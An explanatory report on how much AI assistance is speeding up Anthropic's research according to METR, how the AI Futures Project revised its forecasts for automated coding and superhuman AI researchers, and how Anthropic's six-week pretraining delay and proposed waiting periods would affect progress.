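| Method | Calculation | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI's share of the increase to the old pace | 1 + 0.8 × 1.0 | 1.80 |
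| Do the same with the measured ratio of 1.9 | 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 1.72 |
| Divide the current pace by the pace without AI | 2.0 ÷ 1.2 | 1.67 |
| Take 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale | 2.0^0.8 | 1.74 |

The third method comes closest to the usual meaning of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work. If Anthropic stopped using AI today, hiring and other improvements would still keep its pace at 1.2 times the old rate. AI multiplies that pace by 1.67, bringing it to about twice the old rate. All four methods assume that AI contributed little before October 2025. If it contributed more, the full uplift is larger.

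The gap between 1.7 and 1.8 is small compared with the uncertainty about the total speed-up. With the same 80% share, the first method gives 1.24 if the total is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3.

### Other explanations

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page that dates from 2024, the commenter nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have paid off later at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which would leave much less for AI assistance to explain. The industry-wide speed-up of 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that autumn. Anthropic's models show no speed-up then, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025, even in the public ECI. The whole frontier is also not moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, as it would be if AI assistance had doubled its pace on top of the 2024 change.

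Epoch AI's data support that last point, since the pace of the frontier barely changed after August 2025. But METR measured one company, and a company that starts behind can speed up without changing the pace of the frontier until it takes the lead. Anyone defending the theory also has to explain why the gains came so late, because Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025.

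If the faster progress is a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's trend should be steeper but steady, much as OpenAI's was after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, the trend should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which slightly favours AI assistance, but it is too early to tell.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but thinks METR gives it too much of the credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more of it. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use compute too. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

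pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective research labour and R&D compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, the pace of progress doubles. The extra labour alone therefore accounts for 46% of the increase, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under half. Without extra compute, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the pace.

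Tadepalli shows that Anthropic had a reason to expand its R&D compute in this way, but doesn't show that it did. Whether AI should get credit for the extra compute is also debatable. If Anthropic bought it only because AI gave its researchers more experiments to run, then in one sense AI caused the whole speed-up. But forecasters who want to know what would happen if chips ran short, and governments deciding whether to restrict compute, need to count the compute separately.

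Code output gives another estimate of the increase in labour. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In Tadepalli's model, doubling that output would not double the pace of progress without more compute, but Kwa's figure is a minimum and describes an earlier quarter.

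### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger effect. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that in October the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence.

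Even an accurate answer would not measure the company's rate of progress. Suppose a researcher spends half of a project on work that AI can speed up and half waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first half 12 times faster, the project takes 54% as long, so the researcher completes projects only 1.85 times as fast. The researcher can run other experiments while waiting, but those experiments also need compute.

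One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, although the additional experiments may be less promising than the ones people would have run anyway.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. They used early-2025 tools, so the trial is only weak evidence of how productive people are with current models, but it shows how wrong self-reports can be.

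In February, METR (2026) reported that when it tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. If those who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but could not say how much.

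In a larger survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Respondents reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which add less value than the time saved suggests. The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The October polls were even more casual, so they add little support for METR's 80%.

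### Evidence the public can't see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate which ones depended on missing evidence, but it warns that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

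METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Outside forecasters therefore can't check it for mistakes.

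Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a good reason to keep training methods secret but a weaker one for withholding overall growth rates, though outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence concerns growth rates.

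The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was less informative than the private one about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Publicly, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

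The difference matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

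Faster progress also makes public data go out of date sooner. If Anthropic uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, outsiders miss about seven points of progress at the new pace of 29 points a year, and about four at the old pace. METR avoided this delay by dating each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, but an outside forecaster usually has only the release date.

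More internal data could also show whether the speed-up extends beyond well-specified tasks. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their agents perform on real work, but Anthropic has not released anything as detailed, as Naam complains. METR thinks the AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers may exaggerate the speed-up. But METR also cites evidence that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so the direction of the error is unclear.

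### Who expected it

METR's team had thought a large speed-up unlikely. Progress depends heavily on compute, and research tends to yield diminishing returns, so a company whose training compute keeps growing at the same rate would need a very large increase in something else to double its pace of progress. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the top of that range is the bottom of METR's.

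Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that essay, was not surprised by the result, but he was surprised that METR was surprised. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x with Claude Opus 5.5, and company insiders had been warning about the pace for some time. Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

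A ratio of 1.9 was a small change for anyone who already believed Anthropic's published figure of 1.7. METR's finding on training compute was more informative, because a benchmark trend alone could not rule out faster scaling as the cause of the faster progress.

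## The AI Futures Project's revisions, 2025 to 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to make its fourth big revision in under a year. The group extrapolates capability trends and also models how AI speeds up AI research, so evidence of a speed-up changes both the starting point of its forecasts and the rate of progress they project. It publishes its assumptions in unusual detail, so readers can usually trace why a forecast date changed.

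The group forecasts several milestones, and its dates make sense only with the milestone attached.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | With 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 times as many AI coders as it has researchers, each 30 times as fast as its best human coder |
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
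| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

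The next table gives the median forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who have both worked on all the revisions. SAR is a harder milestone than AC, so the change in the last row is bigger than the dates alone suggest.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
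| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

### The AI 2027 forecasts

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. His median was later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

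The accompanying model extrapolated METR's time horizon to the SC milestone. With every parameter at its median, it predicted an SC in January 2027 if growth was faster than exponential and in September 2028 if growth was exponential. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to have faults he hadn't found.

A second model covered the period after SC. It estimated how long each remaining step would take human researchers, then divided by an assumed speed-up from AI. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to the size of these speed-ups. It puts the total human-only time at well over a century, which the forecast shortens by assuming that AI speeds up research fivefold at SC, 25-fold at SAR and 2,000-fold at ASI.

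Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, a job can never go more than ten times faster if a tenth of it can't be sped up. A 25-fold speed-up therefore requires AI to accelerate at least 96% of the work. Experiments that have to wait for chips could easily make up more than 4% of it.

### December 2025: coding automation moves back

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models with a single simulation that runs in a loop. Its inputs include projections of a leading company's compute and staff. The simulation uses the current level of effective compute to calculate how much coding AIs can do and how good their research taste is (their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). Coding, taste and experiment compute determine the pace of research. Research makes software more efficient, though each gain is harder to find than the last. More efficient software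 and extra training compute then raise effective compute for the next round.

The simulation has three stages. AI automates coding until it reaches AC, improves its research taste until it reaches SAR, and then improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The group runs the simulation many times with parameters drawn from ranges, some supported by data and others based on intuitive guesses. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the simulation.

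The date of AC depends heavily on the time horizon that full automation requires and on the shape of the horizon trend. An AI system that outperformed people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. The group therefore expects each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the one before.

Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon and the target is one working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching it takes 11 doublings, which would take 44 months at four months each. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all 11 would take 27 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

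Switching to exponential growth, with everything else the same, moved Kokotajlo's AC median from 2029 to 2034. With the recent four-month doubling time, exponential growth gave a median of 2030.

The new model predicted SC in December 2031 with Lifland's median parameters. That is three and a quarter years later than the exponential version of the old model predicted, and five years later than the faster version. The table breaks down the five-year difference.

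| Change to the model | Delay to SC |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |

The first change made the gain from faster research fade as ideas get harder to find, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. The old model mistakenly implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. It also gave too much speed-up to AI systems partway to SC. A bug caused half of the excess, and an optimistic method for filling in the intermediate values caused the other half.

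The biggest revision of the series had little to do with AI progress. The group says that improving its forecasting model changed its views more than new evidence did. Adding experiment compute to the model also partly addresses the objection from Amdahl's law, although the group did not present it as a reply.

An explosive takeoff is also less likely in the new model. The group asked how long successive doublings of the research speed-up would take after full automation if only research taste improved. In the old model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so if the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into 20 months. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, so better taste alone can't produce an explosive takeoff. But the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in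 the old model.

Kokotajlo wrote at the time that progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep scaling reinforcement learning so quickly. He considered it possible but unlikely that the faster trend since 2024 was the start of growth towards infinite horizons.

### April 2026: a shorter doubling time

The expected slowdown didn't appear. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's enlarged task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

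A rough exponential calculation shows how much each change matters. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, so reaching three working years would take about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Cutting the doubling time to four months shortens that by 19 months, and lowering the target to one year shortens it by another six. Kokotajlo's AC median moved by only about 18 months in total, probably because later doublings were already getting faster in his model.

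Some of this revision came from a change in METR's test, whose new tasks shortened the measured doubling time before any new model was added. But newer models had also stayed on the fast trend, so the group had good reason to move its dates earlier. The case for the lower horizon requirement is weaker because nobody has measured the horizon at which a company could do without its programmers.

### Grading AI 2027

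The group also compares events with its original scenario. If events keep unfolding at a constant fraction of the predicted speed, later milestones should arrive proportionally later. The scenario put full coding automation about 21 months after publication, so at 65% of the predicted pace it would arrive after 32 months, in late 2027.

That was the pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February. The individual results varied a lot:

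| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Compute growth was mostly on schedule, though the AI Futures Project doubted that any company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

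The AI Futures Project's grade for its time-horizon forecast depended on which prediction it used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, or about on schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

The overall grade also depends on how the results are combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these figures a worse guide. If the pace held at 65%, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

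The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The AI 2027 side replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast, which counts as evidence of real-world usefulness.

The reply has some merit, but uplift matters more than revenue for this scenario because uplift drives its intelligence explosion. The grade was also low because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was close to what they had originally assumed for the start.

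By August, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027. Their biggest miss was on public attention to AI, which had barely risen on the survey they had chosen. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure, but a reader replied that he trusted it more than their impressions, since the people they meet are unusually interested in AI. In one reply, the group agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more. The group also suggested that public attention should perhaps not count at all, because it doesn't affect how fast AI progresses.

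### August 2026: forecasting from uplift

The time horizon had become an awkward basis for forecasting AC because it was unclear how long a horizon AC required. In December, Kokotajlo had asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether AC might need a 100-year horizon. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years if each doubling takes four months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that AC requires, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

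An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate uplift − 1, the extra speed that AI provides. Their simple version assumes that this quantity grows exponentially and needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift − 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that puts AC in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

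| Inputs | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about the target matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The current uplift and its doubling time matter more, and the evidence for both is weak.

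An Anthropic staff survey from April gave an average uplift of 4, while METR's attempt to repeat its developer trial found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo used his judgement to choose a figure of 2, which lies between these estimates.

The doubling time for uplift − 1 comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift − 1 therefore grew twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings at about two months each. But Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the AI Futures Project recalculated as if the model had appeared when the trend predicted. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. They argue that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the result much unless it had grown over time. Kokotajlo still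 chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who expected slower growth.

The full model uses these estimates to set the effective compute that AC requires. It also lets uplift grow faster than exponentially near AC, as AI takes over the last coding tasks. The revenue method relates the leading company's revenue to the ECI. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the group estimated that effective compute was growing at a rate equivalent to 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold, and they had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC.

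All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same AC date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person chose the parameters for all three, with little data to constrain them. The group admits that it may have unintentionally favoured its existing views, though the forecasters mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters.

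The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Halstead lowered his estimate of the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, mainly to allow for factors the model leaves out. Lifland's range was especially wide, with a 10% chance of AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

Two other changes affect how the August dates compare with earlier ones. The model now includes the time needed to train a new system before a software improvement takes effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also decided to assume in its dates that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters had not previously agreed whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so part of any shift in the dates could come from the new assumption.

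### November 2026: the speed-up

Less than three months later, METR's estimates implied a much larger effect from AI than the model had predicted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI assistance alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

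A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. In the earlier worked example with a seven-month doubling time, training compute adds two doublings of effective compute a year and algorithmic progress adds 1.81. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress must add 4.48 doublings a year to raise the total 1.7-fold, about 2.5 times its old rate. In the Greenblatt model that Tadepalli uses, that would take about five times as much effective research labour without extra research compute.

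By November, the speed-up was also about five months ahead of the original scenario. In the group's approximate reproduction of AI 2027's trajectory, it reached 1.7 only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. Research uplift had been one of the weakest categories in the February grading, and in August the group had graded overall progress as slower than the scenario.

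All the forecasters now expected an SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They had used several methods:

| Method | Median or central date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
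| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | mid-2028 |

They also used a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own software research without more chips.

Most of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't count as independent confirmation. The staff reports may exaggerate uplift, but the extrapolation from them ignores further acceleration from automation, so the resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

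### How the filter works

The group got the February date by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, without changing the model or its parameter ranges. As an invented example of how this changes a forecast, suppose 1,000 simulated futures differ only in how strongly AI speeds up research.

| Effect of AI on research | Futures at the start | Futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | Share after filtering | SAR arrives |
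|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 400 | 2 | 5% | 2035 |
| Moderate | 500 | 8 | 20% | 2030 |
| Strong | 100 | 30 | 75% | 2027 |

Only 40 futures remain after filtering. The chance of a strong effect rises from 10% to 75%, and the median SAR date moves from 2030 to 2027. The forecast changes because the observation shifts weight towards parameters that made it likely, while the individual simulations stay the same. If the measurement is noisy, a forecaster can weight every future by how well it fits the measurement instead of discarding all but the closest.

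In the group's version, AI in the surviving futures usually had better research taste than the group had expected. In the median case, it already matched a typical human researcher's taste in September 2026. From that point, with further automation, the simulation reached SAR quickly.

The forecasters then added a second condition, an uncertain estimate of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026, which moved their forecast for SAR later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. In the futures that matched only the November figure, the extra speed had typically grown even faster.

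Filtering can only select among explanations that the simulation contains. Suppose Anthropic's speed-up actually came from a better pretraining method that its staff found without AI, and METR gave AI too much credit. None of the 1,000 futures includes that possibility, so the filter would still keep the same 40. Those futures would show a strong effect of AI on research, and the forecast would project that effect forward.

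A forecaster can allow for this by giving some initial probability to the model or the measurement being wrong. Say this probability is 10%, and that in such cases METR would report a figure like 1.7 about 30% of the time. The chance that the model is right and produces the speed-up is 0.9 × 4%, or 3.6%. The chance that the model or the measurement is wrong and METR reports such a figure is 0.1 × 30%, or 3%. After METR's report, the chance of such an error is therefore 3 / (3.6 + 3), or about 45%. If the forecaster uses the original 10% chance of an SAR in 2027 when there is an error, the overall chance of an SAR that year is about 45% instead of 75%.

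The exact figures depend on the invented inputs, but a result that was very unlikely under a model should reduce confidence in the model as well as change its parameters. The group treats the filtered model as one method among several, which gives some protection if the model is wrong. Its final forecast still depends heavily on the 1.7 figure, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the group sees much less public support for that figure than for the rise in benchmark scores. If METR's lower bound of 1.3 for the total speed-up were correct, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, and filtering at that value would keep a very different group of futures.

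### Why the forecast was wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameters and faults in the model's structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations is that the model underestimates how much AI speeds up coding when it is close to the AC milestone. This fits their calculation that each additional ECI point must recently have been raising research uplift by a larger factor than before. If it is right, the December 2025 revision went too far, because its largest change was to reduce the speed-up from AI that can't yet fully automate coding.

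Research taste is another plausible source of the error. In August, Halstead cited unpublished results from P-Zero Research, an Australian organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The forecasting model wasn't using research taste to predict when AC would arrive. Halstead also warned that the model's compute and staff projections dated from the previous December and did not properly account for rumours that pretraining gains would produce unusually fast progress in 2026. If pretraining gains explain much of the speed-up, AI assistance explains less of it, and the filtered forecast is too early.

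Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, agrees with moving the dates earlier but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. He also argues that forecasters should have made much of this change months sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been openly describing their faster progress.

The August inputs support that last criticism. Anthropic's surveys had suggested that uplift − 1 doubles every 3.5 months, which in the simple calculation gives AC in November 2027 instead of May 2028. Kokotajlo had reason to be cautious because staff surveys are poor evidence, but he moved away from the faster figure partly because his colleagues expected slower growth. Lifland and colleagues published the November update quickly and said it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main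 conclusions.

In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for TED-AI weren't getting closer and asked which milestones might resolve the disagreement. Lifland agreed that the gap was somewhat concerning. By November, their medians for SAR were in the same year, mostly because of the same METR report. If METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high, both forecasts will probably be too early.

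## Anthropic's six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Forecasters who account for this decision have to estimate how far the delay sets back progress, and reasonable methods give estimates from two or three days to six weeks.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the delay as a way to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei expects to offset only part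 of the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

### From six weeks to three days

In the naive estimate, the delay is a level shift that moves METR's trend line six weeks later without changing its slope. Six weeks is 1.38 months, which at a doubling time of 3.6 months is 0.38 of a doubling. Since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, the time horizon on any given date is about 23% shorter than it would have been without the delay, for example 12.3 hours instead of 16.

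That would be right if everything that improves Anthropic's models stopped for six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that a pause in which research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The group's forecasting model defines milestones by effective compute, which research keeps raising during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting with the models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November, so the delayed model should be somewhat better than one started on time. The main loss is six weeks of help from the new model.

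By a rough calculation, that loss could be small. Suppose research goes 6% faster with the new model than with the best model already in use. Going without the new model for 42 days then delays later milestones by 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days. If research goes 25% faster, the delay is about eight days. Milestones that Anthropic would have reached before the new model was ready aren't delayed.

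A new generation of models could easily speed up research by more than 6%, and Lifland thinks the published estimate is slightly too low. The estimate also depends on assumptions about what drives progress. If progress came mostly from larger pretraining runs, delaying one would set progress back by much closer to the full six weeks.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" for a different reason. He argues that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese companies. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A company could therefore lose a meaningful commercial advantage by releasing a model six weeks late, even if the delay set its research back by only a few days.

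### Why one company's pause has a limited effect

The date when a dangerous capability first appears depends on whichever company is ahead. Suppose the leader is seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival, the median lead on the ECI. If it stops all work for six weeks, it stays one week ahead and the pause delays the frontier by six weeks. If it stops for six months, the rival overtakes it after seven weeks, so the pause delays the frontier by only seven weeks. A pause by the company in second place doesn't delay the frontier at all. An industry-wide pause avoids this problem until companies outside the agreement catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is".

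The example treats the rival's pace as fixed, but a rival that learns from the leader may slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind US companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. On this view, the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any US lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

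### Checking a delay against a private schedule

Outsiders can't measure a delay unless they know when training would otherwise have started. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough to proceed.

Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a frontier model by more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic therefore made the decision before METR published its report on 5 November, although METR's team had been working inside the company since August.

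Public capability data won't resolve this question. Even the naive estimate of the effect, 0.38 of a doubling, is smaller than the half-doubling scatter assumed in the earlier detection example, and an effect of two or three days would be too small to detect.

A waiting period could be easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each model version with an auditor. The filed hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, would show which version the developer registered and when. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The auditor would still need access to the company's systems to check that nobody used the model early. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes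 that such access currently depends on company policy, though Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

### Mandatory waiting periods

Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days, at least initially, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

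| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two analyses broadly agree, as expected, since both rely on the same group's modelling. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

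A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would slow research more than Anthropic's single six-week delay because its effect would recur. Suppose AI makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the extra 0.7 doubles every 100 days. With a 60-day wait, researchers use an older model that adds only 0.7 × 2^(−0.6), or 0.46. Research then runs at 1.46 times the pace without AI, 14% slower than with the newest model. Once the newest model adds 7, the same wait slows research by 30%. These figures slightly overstate the effect, because slower research also narrows the gap between the newest model and the older one.

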